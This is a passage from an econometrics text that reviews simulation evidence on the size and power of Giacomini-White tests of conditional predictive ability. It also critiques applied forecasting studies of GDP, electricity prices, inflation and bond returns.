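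## Simulation evidence on size and power

Simulations can show how well the tests work with realistic numbers of forecasts. Measuring size requires artificial data that satisfy the null, which are hard to produce for the conditional null because ordinary processes violate it. Some researchers construct outcomes or loss differentials directly. Others estimate forecasting models on artificial data, which is harder but closer to practice.

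### Outcomes constructed from the forecasts

The 2003 working paper by Giacomini and White starts with a real series, the monthly change in US consumer price inflation from 1959 to 1998. One forecast is the mean of the latest m values, and the other comes from a first-order autoregression estimated on the same window. Giacomini and White then replace the real outcome with the midpoint of the two forecasts plus a normal shock. The midpoint condition holds by construction, so the conditional null is true.

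The simulations used five estimation windows, from 36 to 360 months, which left between 432 and 108 forecasts, and three shock variances, with 10,000 artificial samples for each combination. The test function consisted of a constant and the latest loss differential. A test with a nominal size of 10% rejected the true null between 8.8% and 9.9% of the time.

The shock variance cannot affect the results, though Giacomini and White remark only that it does not seem to. Under the null, the loss differential is twice the gap between the forecasts times the shock, so larger shocks only rescale the loss differentials, which leaves the test statistic unchanged. The simulations with the three variances are therefore repeated runs of the same experiment.

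In the power simulations, the expected loss differential equals ρ times the most recent one, with ρ between 0.05 and 0.5. The test rejected more than half the time once ρ reached 0.15 to 0.2. This is fairly good, but it is for a 10% test. A 5% test would have a little under 40% power where the 10% test has 50%.

The alternative is also odd. To produce a given expected loss differential, the conditional mean of the outcome must move away from the midpoint of the two forecasts by an amount inversely proportional to the gap between them. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest loss differential is 1, the conditional mean moves by 0.1 when the forecasts differ by 1, but by 2, or two standard deviations of the shock, when they differ by 0.05. It is hard to think of an economic reason for outcomes to become so predictable just when two forecasters nearly agree.

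Estimation error produces much weaker autocorrelation. In the running example with m = 25, the first autocorrelation of the loss differential is only −0.01. A test whose test function consists of a constant and the latest loss differential would need well over 100,000 forecasts to detect this with 80% power.

The 2006 article by Giacomini and White has a different design. McCracken says the first of its two simulations satisfies the unconditional null only on average over the evaluation period, not at every date. The second simulates loss differentials directly. He objects that they do not come from a data-generating process and a forecasting exercise, so the simulation does not show that estimated models could produce them.

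The objection applies less strongly to the 2003 design, which has actual forecasts with estimated coefficients and an outcome for which the null is true. But the coefficients describe consumer prices, and the artificial outcome never enters the estimation window. Someone forecasting that outcome would presumably have used its past values. The experiment shows that the chi-squared approximation is accurate with normal shocks and at least 100 or so forecasts, but not how the test performs when the forecaster estimates a model of the outcome.

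### Size with real forecasts

McCracken filled this gap in 2020 by simulating a rolling-window process whose conditional mean is always half the rolling mean that the forecaster compares with zero. He used normal shocks, windows of 25, 75, 125 and 175 observations, between 25 and 1,000 forecasts, and horizons of 1, 3 and 12 periods, with 5,000 simulated samples per case.

The simulations cover two versions of the test, both with a nominal size of 5%. The t-test uses only a constant as the test function, and the Wald test adds the latest loss differential. Both use the plain variance for one-step forecasts and a Newey-West estimator for longer horizons. The table shows how often each test rejected the null when it was true, with the range across the four windows.

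| Forecasts n | t-test, horizon 1 | t-test, horizon 12 | Wald, horizon 1 | Wald, horizon 3 | Wald, horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5–7% | 17–19% | 11% | 24–26% | 37–41% |
| 75 | 5–6% | 10–13% | 7–8% | 15–17% | 16–18% |
| 175 | 4–6% | 8–10% | 6–7% | 12–13% | 11–13% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7–8% | 5% | 8–9% | 8–9% |

The one-step t-test works well even with 25 forecasts. The Wald test needs more data, and at horizon 12 with 25 forecasts it rejects a true null about 40% of the time. In that case, each loss differential is paired with the one from 12 periods earlier, the latest available at the forecast date, so the analyst has only 13 pairs from which to estimate two long-run variances and a long-run covariance.

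Part of the remaining distortion comes from the bandwidth. McCracken's rule gives a bandwidth of 3 with 25 forecasts and 7 with 1,000, but twelve-step forecasts can produce autocorrelation at up to 11 lags. The alternatives he tried did no better, which suggests there is no easy fix within the HAC approach.

### Power when the forecaster's window is wrong

The null is true for McCracken's process only if the forecaster's window matches the one in the process, so he measured power by letting the two differ. The next table gives rejection rates for the one-step t-test, first with 175 forecasts and then with 1,000. The rates where the windows match are the test's size.

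| Window in the process | Forecaster uses 25 | Forecaster uses 75 | Forecaster uses 125 | Forecaster uses 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5%, 5% | 8%, 7% | 12%, 10% | 14%, 12% |
| 75 | 15%, 49% | 4%, 5% | 7%, 5% | 8%, 7% |
| 125 | 17%, 68% | 8%, 14% | 5%, 5% | 5%, 5% |
| 175 | 20%, 77% | 8%, 19% | 6%, 9% | 6%, 5% |

Power never exceeds 20% with 175 forecasts. With 1,000, it ranges from 5% to 77%, and it reaches 80% at horizon 3. A forecaster who uses 175 observations when the process depends on 125 violates the null at every date, but even with 1,000 forecasts the test rejects no more often than it would if the null were true.

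Power is higher when the forecaster's window is too short than when it is too long. This is because a short window also makes the forecasts unequal on average. If the process depends on w observations and the forecaster uses a smaller number m, the zero forecast has the lower expected squared error, by

(w − m) / (m(w + 1))

times the variance of the outcome. With w = 175 and m = 25, the difference is 0.034. In the reverse case, with w = 25 and m = 175, the same kind of calculation gives only about 0.003. Much of the power in the table is therefore power to detect a difference in average accuracy, for which nobody needs a conditional test.

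The rejection rate can fall as the number of forecasts grows. With a process window of 25 and a forecaster's window of 175, the t-test rejects 18% of the time with 75 forecasts and 12% with 1,000. A mean of 175 observations hardly changes over 75 periods, so the estimation error favours the same forecast for most of the sample. The plain variance does not account for this persistence. Many of the rejections with 75 forecasts are therefore due to chance in the estimation window, and the test would favour different forecasts in different samples.

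Adding the latest loss differential does not help in these cases. With a process window of 175, a forecaster's window of 25 and 1,000 forecasts, the one-step Wald test rejects 67% of the time, compared with 77% for the t-test. The extra variable predicts little here and raises the critical value. At horizon 12 with 25 forecasts, the Wald test rejects a false null 38% to 43% of the time, about as often as it rejects a true one, so a rejection there is almost no evidence against the null.

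McCracken also applied the rolling-window forecaster to data from his fixed-window process, whose outcomes fluctuate around half the mean of an initial sample. The t-test's power was at most 33% with up to 175 forecasts, and between 13% and 75% with 1,000. In some cases the rejection rate fell and then rose as the number of forecasts grew. With a process window of 175, a forecaster's window of 125 and a horizon of 12, it was 18% with 25 forecasts, 12% with 125 and 25% with 1,000. The fall is probably due to the fading size distortion, and only the rise to power.

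### Power when the horizon is wrong

The Wald test does much better in one set of cases. McCracken generated data that satisfy the null for forecasts three periods ahead, but had the forecaster predict one period ahead. The Wald test rejected in 78% to 90% of samples with 75 forecasts, depending on the window, and in at least 96% with 175 forecasts. The rates were slightly higher for a process built for twelve-step forecasts. The t-test rejected in only 16% to 22% of samples with 75 forecasts.

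McCracken describes these as cases where the forecaster's horizon is longer than the process's, but his tables show the high power when it is shorter, which makes more sense. The three-step process contains overlapping shocks, which give neighbouring outcomes a correlation of nearly 0.5. A three-step forecaster cannot exploit this correlation because all the overlapping shocks arrive after the forecast, but a one-step forecaster has already seen some of them. The one-step loss differential is therefore strongly autocorrelated, and the latest loss differential is the right variable for detecting that.

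This result agrees with the good power that Giacomini and White found against autocorrelated loss differentials. The test can detect strong predictability from a variable in the test function, even in moderate samples. In the wrong-window cases the predictability is much weaker, and the latest loss differential captures little of it.

Another group of high rejection rates that McCracken reports looks suspicious. With a one-step process and a window of 25, the t-test for forecasts 24 periods ahead rejects 72% of the time with 75 forecasts and 97% with 175. But the process's autocovariances imply an expected t-statistic of only about 0.7 with 75 forecasts and 1.0 with 175, which would normally give rejection rates closer to 20%. The same calculation fits his results well with a window of 75. An error in the simulation seems more likely than a sudden gain in power.

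### Tests of average accuracy

The unconditional null is easier to simulate because it holds for an ordinary process, a constant plus noise, if the constant has the right magnitude. McCracken used this design in 2019 with the same windows, numbers of forecasts, 5,000 samples and nominal size of 5%. For one-step forecasts with a rolling window, the t-test with a Newey-West variance rejected the true null 7% to 9% of the time with 25 forecasts, 4% to 6% with 175 and 3% with 1,000. At horizon 12 with 25 forecasts, it rejected 18% to 20% of the time.

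With a fixed window, the one-step test's statistic diverges as n grows, and the test rejected the true null 9% to 15% of the time with 25 forecasts and 34% to 70% of the time with 1,000. The t-test of the conditional null avoids this problem. On data from McCracken's fixed-window process, it rejected a true null 5% of the time with 1,000 forecasts.

Power against unequal average accuracy was again low, mostly below 20% unless there were 1,000 forecasts. In a few cases the test rejected a false null less often than a true one. When the constant was set to make the forecasts equally accurate with a window of 125 but the forecaster used a window of 175, the rolling mean was slightly better on average. The test rejected only 2% of the time in this case, even with 1,000 forecasts.

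These simulations use normal shocks. Zhu and Timmermann use the same process and forecasts with reversed lognormal shocks, which are a harder case. They compare three tests with a nominal size of 5%: the one-step statistic with the plain variance, its Newey-West version, and the subsample t-test with two blocks.

The table shows how often each test rejected the true unconditional null in the most skewed case (lognormal parameter 1.5) with a rolling window of 10.

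| Forecasts n | Plain variance | Newey-West | Two-block subsample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 38% | 9% |
| 200 | 45% | 38% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 34% | 8% |
| 20,000 | 56% | 22% | 6% |

The plain-variance test gets worse with more data because it estimates the wrong quantity. The Newey-West test improves, but very slowly, probably because a few very large shocks dominate the variance estimate and make it very noisy even at n = 20,000. A short bandwidth cannot be the main reason at that sample size, because Zhu and Timmermann's rule gives about 20 lags and the loss differential is autocorrelated at only 10.

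The shocks in this case are extremely skewed, with an upper limit of 0.34 standard deviations above zero and no lower limit. Few macroeconomic series look like this, although losses on a portfolio of insurance contracts might. With a parameter of 0.5 and the same window of 10, the shocks are still clearly skewed, but all three tests have a size between 5% and 6% at n = 20,000. At n = 100 the Newey-West test has a size of 7.3%, worse than the 5.5% of the test using the plain variance, because it estimates more from the same data.

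This design can measure size only for the unconditional null. The conditional null is false throughout, so all these rejections would be correct in a test of that null.

### Self-normalised tests for longer horizons

The worst size distortions in McCracken's conditional tests occur at long horizons, where the analyst has to estimate a long-run variance. *Self-Normalized Tests for Multistep Conditional Predictive Ability* (Chen and Lai, 2026) proposes tests that avoid this step. Like the subsample t-test, these tests divide the average by another quantity that depends on the unknown long-run variance in the same way, so the variance cancels.

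Suppose first that the test function is a single variable. As before, let Zₜ₊ₖ = hₜdₜ₊ₖ be the product of that variable and the loss differential k periods ahead. The analyst subtracts the sample mean from each product and adds up the results one at a time, recording the running total. The range is the highest value of this running total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. The test statistic is

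Q = (sum of all products)² / (range of the running total)²

Four products are too few for a real test, but they show how the statistic works. If the products are 3, −1, 3 and −1, their sum is 4 and their mean is 1. The deviations from the mean are 2, −2, 2 and −2, and their running total is 2, 0, 2 and 0. Its range is 2, so Q = 16/4 = 4. If the same products come in the order 3, 3, −1 and −1, the running total becomes 2, 4, 2 and 0, the range doubles to 4, and Q falls to 1. The plain variance is unchanged, but the range is larger because similar values follow one another, which also raises the long-run variance.

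In large samples, the numerator and the denominator are both proportional to the long-run variance, so the distribution of Q under the null does not depend on it. If the products have a nonzero mean, the numerator grows with n, but the range in the denominator does not grow in the same way because it uses demeaned products. For any fixed nonzero mean, the test therefore rejects the null with near certainty once n is large enough.

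With several variables in the test function, Chen and Lai replace the squared range with a matrix. Let Tⱼ be the running total after j observations, now a column with one entry per variable, divided by √n. The statistic is

Q = n · Z̄′ U⁻¹ Z̄,  with U = (1/n) Σ TⱼTⱼ′

The matrix also accounts for correlation between the variables, and the analyst does not have to choose a bandwidth. The limiting distributions are not standard, so Chen and Lai simulated the critical values from 10,000 random walks of 200,000 steps each. At the 5% level, the critical values are 3.07 for the range-based test with one variable and 103 for the matrix test with two. The second is so large because U is typically much smaller than the long-run variance it replaces.

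Chen and Lai simulate loss differentials directly rather than generating forecasts. In their main design, the loss differential is δxₜ plus a normal error with the overlap that multi-step forecasts would produce, where xₜ is an autoregression with variance 1. The null is true if δ = 0. They use horizons of 2 and 3, between 50 and 400 forecasts, and 5,000 samples per case. They compare against the Giacomini-White test, run with the default Newey-West settings in a standard R package.

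The table shows the size of nominal 5% tests when xₜ has an autocorrelation of 0.8. The matrix and HAC tests use a constant and xₜ as the test function, and the range-based test uses xₜ alone.

| Forecasts n | Giacomini-White with HAC | Matrix test | Range-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.3% | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| 200 | 12.1% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 400 | 11.6% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

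Chen and Lai label these results as horizon 2, but they probably belong to horizon 3. Their test of average accuracy should have about the same size in both designs, and its rejection rates match only if the two horizon labels in the main design are swapped. The labeling matters little for comparing the matrix and HAC tests, because across both horizons and all levels of persistence in this design, the matrix test rejected a true null 4% to 6% of the time and the HAC test 8% to 16%.

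To study power, Chen and Lai set δ = 0.2. The forecasts are then still equally accurate on average, so tests of average accuracy have no difference to detect. They present power only in graphs, and report that the power of both new tests rises steadily with n and that the HAC test sometimes rejects more often than the matrix test. They attribute this partly to the HAC test's inflated size. That is plausible, but they do not adjust the tests to have the same size, so it remains unclear how much power is lost through self-normalisation. Some loss is likely, because the matrix U stays random however large the sample is.

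The alternative is also favourable to the test, because xₜ explains nearly 4% of the variance of the loss differential and the analyst has included exactly that variable in the test function. In the running example with a window of 25, even the best possible test function would explain only 1%. In their second design, where relative accuracy depends on a randomly drawn state, the predictable share of the variance is about 4% to 6%.

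McCracken's objection to Giacomini and White's simulated loss differentials applies here too. The design has no estimation window, so it cannot show how the tests perform under the dependence that rolling estimation creates or the changing variance caused by a changing gap between forecasts. It also omits the case where the HAC test performed worst, 25 forecasts at horizon 12. The results are still good evidence that self-normalisation controls size better than a common software default when forecasts overlap by one or two periods.

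### Why power matters more than size

If the conditional null is almost never true for estimated forecasts, rejecting it is almost never a mistake, whatever the test's size. A rule that always rejected, regardless of the data, would nearly always be right, but it would have a size of 100% and be useless. The accurate 5% size in many of these simulations therefore limits an error that analysts would rarely be in a position to make.

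Treating a failure to reject as evidence that the forecasts are equally good is a mistake, and it is more serious when the test has low power. In McCracken's simulations with a process window of 75, a forecaster's window of 175 and 175 forecasts, the t-test fails to reject the false null 92% of the time. It would fail to reject a true null about 95% of the time. Someone who initially gave the null a 50% chance of being true should therefore raise that probability only to about 51% when the test fails to reject.

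The simulations of average accuracy show the same problem in a more ordinary process. When the data are a constant plus noise and the forecasts use a rolling window, the unconditional null is true but the conditional null is false at every date. McCracken's t-test rejected 4% to 6% of the time with 175 forecasts. It therefore has good size as a test of the unconditional null, but its power as a test of the conditional null is no better than that of rejecting at random in one sample out of 20.

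Size still matters somewhat to an analyst who regards very small violations of the null as harmless, because the test rejects about as often under a tiny violation as it would if the null were exactly true. A Wald test at horizon 12 with 25 forecasts would then reject in about 40% of samples in which the loss differential contains nothing worth predicting, and a forecaster who switched between methods as a result would be following noise.

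## How applied studies use the test and what their results show

Papers that report a Giacomini-White test differ in the hypothesis they test. Some test whether a few chosen variables predict relative accuracy, and others test only whether average losses are equal. Neither approach tests the full conditional null.

### A conditional test read as a ranking

The 2003 working paper by Giacomini and White applies the test to a forecaster with too many predictors. The data are 146 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998. The targets are four measures of real activity, including industrial production and employment, and four price indexes. A regression on all the other series would have almost as many coefficients as the estimation window has months. The paper compares three ways around this:

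- Sequential selection starts with about 130 predictors and some lags of the target, and drops those that are not significant at the 1% level.
- Diffusion indexes replace the predictors with up to 12 principal components, which are weighted averages that capture much of their common movement.
- Bayesian shrinkage keeps every predictor but pulls its coefficient toward zero.

Giacomini and White use an autoregression and a random walk as benchmarks. They re-estimate every method on a rolling window of 150 months plus the forecast horizon of 1, 6 or 12 months, which leaves about 300 forecasts per series. The test function consists, as usual, of a constant and the latest loss differential, so the tests check only two implications of the conditional null.

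For real activity, shrinkage outperformed the autoregression in 11 of 12 comparisons and diffusion indexes did so in 7. Sequential selection was the worst method overall and often did worse than even the random walk, probably because it tended to keep too many predictors, sometimes 40 or more. For prices, the three methods were mostly indistinguishable from the autoregression. Giacomini and White warn against generalising, because a sample with so few observations per parameter may unfairly disadvantage sequential selection.

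These conclusions concern which method is better, although the paper argues for asking when each method is better. For one-month forecasts of industrial production, shrinkage has a lower predicted loss than the autoregression in every month, so the decision rule would never have switched methods. The latest loss differential therefore had no practical use in this comparison.

"Outperformed" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that the test rejects at the 10% level and the decision rule would have picked the method in more than half of the months. A method could meet this standard and still have the higher average loss. Suppose its predicted loss is 0.1 lower than the other method's in 60% of months and 0.4 higher in the rest. The rule picks it in most months, but its predicted loss is 0.10 higher on average.

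There is also reason for caution about the p-values. Ten pairs of methods, eight series, three horizons and two loss functions make 480 tests, of which about 48 would reject at the 10% level if every null were true. Eleven rejections out of twelve are hard to attribute to chance, but an isolated rejection elsewhere is weak evidence. In describing the application, Giacomini and White cite only their theorem for one-step forecasts. If they used its variance estimator, which ignores autocorrelation, for the overlapping 6- and 12-month forecasts, those p-values are probably too small.

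For prices, the failure to reject means that the test could not distinguish the forecasts, not that they are equally good. Under squared error, if all four forecasts differ, the autoregression can tie with at most one of the three other methods, as in the example of the three banks, so at least two of the three nulls are false, whatever the p-values. The samples were also not large enough to detect small violations. In the running example with a window of 151 months, a test with an ideal test function would need about 2,400 forecasts to detect estimation error with 80% power.

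### Average accuracy under a conditional name

Attolico's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Opening the Black Box*, estimates Singapore's current-quarter GDP growth before the official release. It describes the Giacomini-White test as a test of conditional accuracy, but Attolico regresses the loss differential on an intercept alone, with no variables known at the forecast date. With a variance estimator that allows for autocorrelation, this is a test of equal average loss.

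The thesis evaluates six newer models, including penalised regressions and a neural network, and three combinations of them. It compares each with a random walk, a third-order autoregression and a dynamic factor model, which summarises many series with a few common factors, over the 26 quarters from early 2017 to mid-2023. All 27 tests reject equal conditional predictive ability in favour of the newer methods, and the largest p-value is about 0.0001.

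Attolico uses an expanding window, which Giacomini and White's theory excludes. This is probably a minor problem, since the data available for estimation grow only from about 108 quarters to 133. The variance is a bigger problem. His error figures imply that the elastic net, a penalised regression, had a mean squared error 10.6 lower than the autoregression's. The difference averaged 56 in the four pandemic quarters of 2020 and 2.4 in the other 22, so those four quarters account for about 80% of the total.

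These averages limit how significant the result could be with the ordinary variance. If the loss differential had been constant within each of the two periods, the standard error of its mean would be about 3.9 and the t-statistic 2.7. Any variation within the periods would lower the t-statistic further. But the reported Wald statistic of 27.3 corresponds to a t-statistic of 5.2, which implies a standard error of only 2.0.

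The difference comes from the Lumley-Heagerty estimator, which applies data-dependent weights to the sample autocovariances. The estimated autocorrelation must have been strongly negative. In a sample of 26 this may well be an artefact, because after the mean is subtracted, the sample variance plus twice the sum of all the sample autocovariances is exactly zero. An estimator that gives much weight to long lags can therefore produce an estimate that is far too small. With the ordinary variance, the p-value of 0.00002 would be about 0.01 at best.

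The elastic net may well be better than the autoregression, since its root mean squared error was still 40% lower outside the pandemic. But the 27 rejections all depend heavily on the same four quarters, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

Attolico also concludes that the combination with exponential weights, which favours models with small recent errors, is especially valuable in turbulent times. The tests cannot support this, because they compare each method only with the benchmarks, not with other combinations or across periods. In addition, one of the thesis's formulas makes the weights for a quarter depend on errors up to and including that quarter. The combined weight on the two models that did worst in the pandemic falls from 83% in the first quarter of 2020 to zero in the second, when the slump came. If the combination used these weights to forecast that same quarter,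 it relied on the outcome it was supposed to predict.

Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, also study Singapore, forecasting daily changes in the wholesale electricity price from 2018 to 2023. They compare 15 models using 619 predictors, and list the Giacomini-White test among several ways to check whether machine learning beats a simple benchmark such as ordinary least squares. This comparison again concerns average loss. Their training window also expands, which matters more here because the training sample grows by more than half during the evaluation period, and a complex model may improve relative to a simple one as the sample grows.

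Every model is significantly better than all four of the study's naive benchmarks at the 1% level in a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test. The advantage over an autoregressive benchmark is no longer significant in the Clark-West test, which corrects for the noise that extra parameters add to a larger model's forecasts. This is surprising, because the correction favours the larger model. The Clark-West statistic can be smaller than the Diebold-Mariano statistic only if its standard error is larger, and a few extreme price movements may have caused that.

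In a separate analysis, Cai and colleagues find that the forecasts do better relative to the benchmarks in volatile markets and during economic expansions. But they sort days into rising and falling markets by the same price change they are forecasting, with cut-offs from the whole 2003–2023 period, so a forecaster could not have known in advance which group a day would fall into. The comparison shows when the gains occurred but does not test whether anyone could have predicted them.

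### Which variables predict relative accuracy

Granziera and Sekhposyan use the test for a question closer to the one it was designed for. They forecast US industrial production and consumer price inflation 1 and 12 months ahead with an autoregression and with 117 models that each add one economic variable to it. They estimate each model on the latest 120 months of data and evaluate the forecasts over 1970 to 2016. For the test, they pair a constant with one conditioning variable at a time and use a Newey-West variance.

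Tests of average accuracy seldom reject equal accuracy, and when they do, the autoregression is usually the better forecast. For inflation 12 months ahead, only the model with the real money supply is significantly better than the autoregression. The conditional tests reject more often, particularly for industrial production at the longer horizon. Granziera and Sekhposyan conclude that the larger models are most useful when the economy or the financial system is under stress. For example, adding housing starts to an autoregression for output growth does not significantly improve the forecasts on average (p = 0.27), but the gains are concentrated around recessions.

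According to their description, the charts of conditional results show p-values for the coefficient on the conditioning variable alone. This tests whether the loss differential moves with the variable, rather than the joint hypothesis that the mean and the covariance are both zero. If one forecast were better by the same amount in every state, the joint hypothesis would be false, but the coefficient would still be zero. The narrower test is arguably more useful for their purpose, since a constant advantage gives no reason to switch forecasts.

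The number of rejections is harder to interpret because, for each target and horizon, the charts show only the two conditioning variables that produced the most rejections. The full list of variables covers business conditions, financial stress, uncertainty and past performance. After a correction for multiple testing, rejections are substantially less frequent, though still more common than in the tests of average accuracy.

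One of the conditioning variables, the official US recession dates, also breaks the rule that the test function must be known at the forecast date. These dates come out with a long delay and rely on later data. A month later labeled a recession is more likely to precede a bad shock to output. Because the loss differential depends on that shock, it can be correlated with the label even when the null is true. A rejection with this variable shows that relative accuracy differed between months later labeled recessions and those later labeled expansions.

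Granziera and Sekhposyan recognise the delay and add indicators that a forecaster could have followed at the time. One of these equals 1 when unemployment is above 6%. This indicator and past performance are the two most successful conditioning variables at the 12-month horizon. However, the indicator equals 1 in 46% of the months, so it measures a weak labour market rather than recessions. The financial indexes do best at the one-month horizon, but they are also revised series, and their original versions are mostly unavailable for the period.

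The pattern is different in the bond market. In *Predicting Bond Return Predictability*, Borup, Eriksen and colleagues (2022) use a version of the test that compares several methods at once to study forecasts of the extra return on long-term bonds. The expectations hypothesis implies that this extra return is not predictable. They find that it is more predictable when economic activity is high and uncertainty is low. The return forecasts they build from this result are still highest in recessions, which is compatible with the first finding because a forecast's level is separate from its accuracy.

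The full conditional null cannot hold for more than two different forecasts, so rejecting it adds little. The result is useful because it shows that activity and uncertainty help to predict which methods will do well.

### Whether switching lowered the loss

A significant coefficient may still be too small or too unstable to exploit. Granziera and Sekhposyan check this by applying the decision rule to later data, with coefficients estimated on the latest ten years of loss differentials.

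They also try a rule that takes a weighted average of the two forecasts. For each past month, they record a 1 if the larger model had the smaller squared error and a 0 otherwise, then regress this indicator on the conditioning variable. The fitted value estimates the probability that the larger model's forecast will be closer next time, and they use it as that model's weight.

The first column of numbers in the table shows how many of the 117 models had a lower root mean squared error with switching than the autoregression did, averaged over the conditioning variables. The other two columns show the largest reduction in this error from the averaging rule, first relative to the autoregression and then relative to a simple average of the two forecasts.

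| Target and horizon | Models for which switching helped | Largest gain over the autoregression | Largest gain over a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 59 | 12% | 4% |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 66 | 16% | 11% |
| Inflation, 1 month | 29 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Inflation, 12 months | 40 | 8.5% | 10.5% |

Switching helped for about half of the models of industrial production and failed for most models of inflation. The largest reduction, 21%, came from one of a very large number of combinations of model and conditioning variable, and nobody could have known in 1979 which one to choose.

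Beating the autoregression also doesn't show that a switching rule can predict which model will do better. If the larger model was better throughout, a rule that often selects it will beat the autoregression anyway. Granziera and Sekhposyan check the averaging rule more directly by dropping the conditioning variable and letting the weight depend only on how often the larger model was more accurate in the past. This version seldom did better than the original, which suggests that the conditioning variables contain useful information.

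They also tried using the larger model only when the estimated coefficients were statistically significant. This stricter rule did slightly worse than following the point estimates. A forecaster who has to choose one of the two forecasts anyway loses little by acting on weak evidence, so waiting for significance can mean missing gains. In Zhu and Timmermann's work on rotating between forecasts, however, switching with weak instruments rarely improved forecasts of stock returns.

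*Predicting Bond Return Predictability* reports that combining methods chosen for their predicted performance improved real-time estimates of expected bond returns and made investors better off. This result is stronger than a rejection of equal predictive ability alone, because the forecaster has to predict relative accuracy before seeing the outcome.

In their electricity study, Cai and colleagues calculate that an investor would accept a risk-free return of 77% in place of trading on the forecasts of one boosted-tree model. This figure measures the value of the forecasts, not the value of being able to predict which forecast will be better. The calculation also treats the wholesale price as the price of an asset that an investor can hold from one day to the next, although electricity is expensive to store.

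Their forecast combinations are more relevant to switching. Weights based on each model's past squared errors did worse than equal weights on all four of their measures of fit. Weights chosen to minimise the combination's overall error did better than both of these, especially with a penalty for combining models whose forecasts are highly correlated. Past performance helped here only when the weights took account of how the models' errors were related.

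The Singapore GDP forecasts show that a model's past accuracy can be misleading. Principal component regression had by far the smallest errors of the nine individual models during the pandemic, and Attolico's exponential weighting gave it more weight from the third quarter of 2020 until early 2022. But over the ten quarters after the pandemic, it had the largest mean squared error of the nine.
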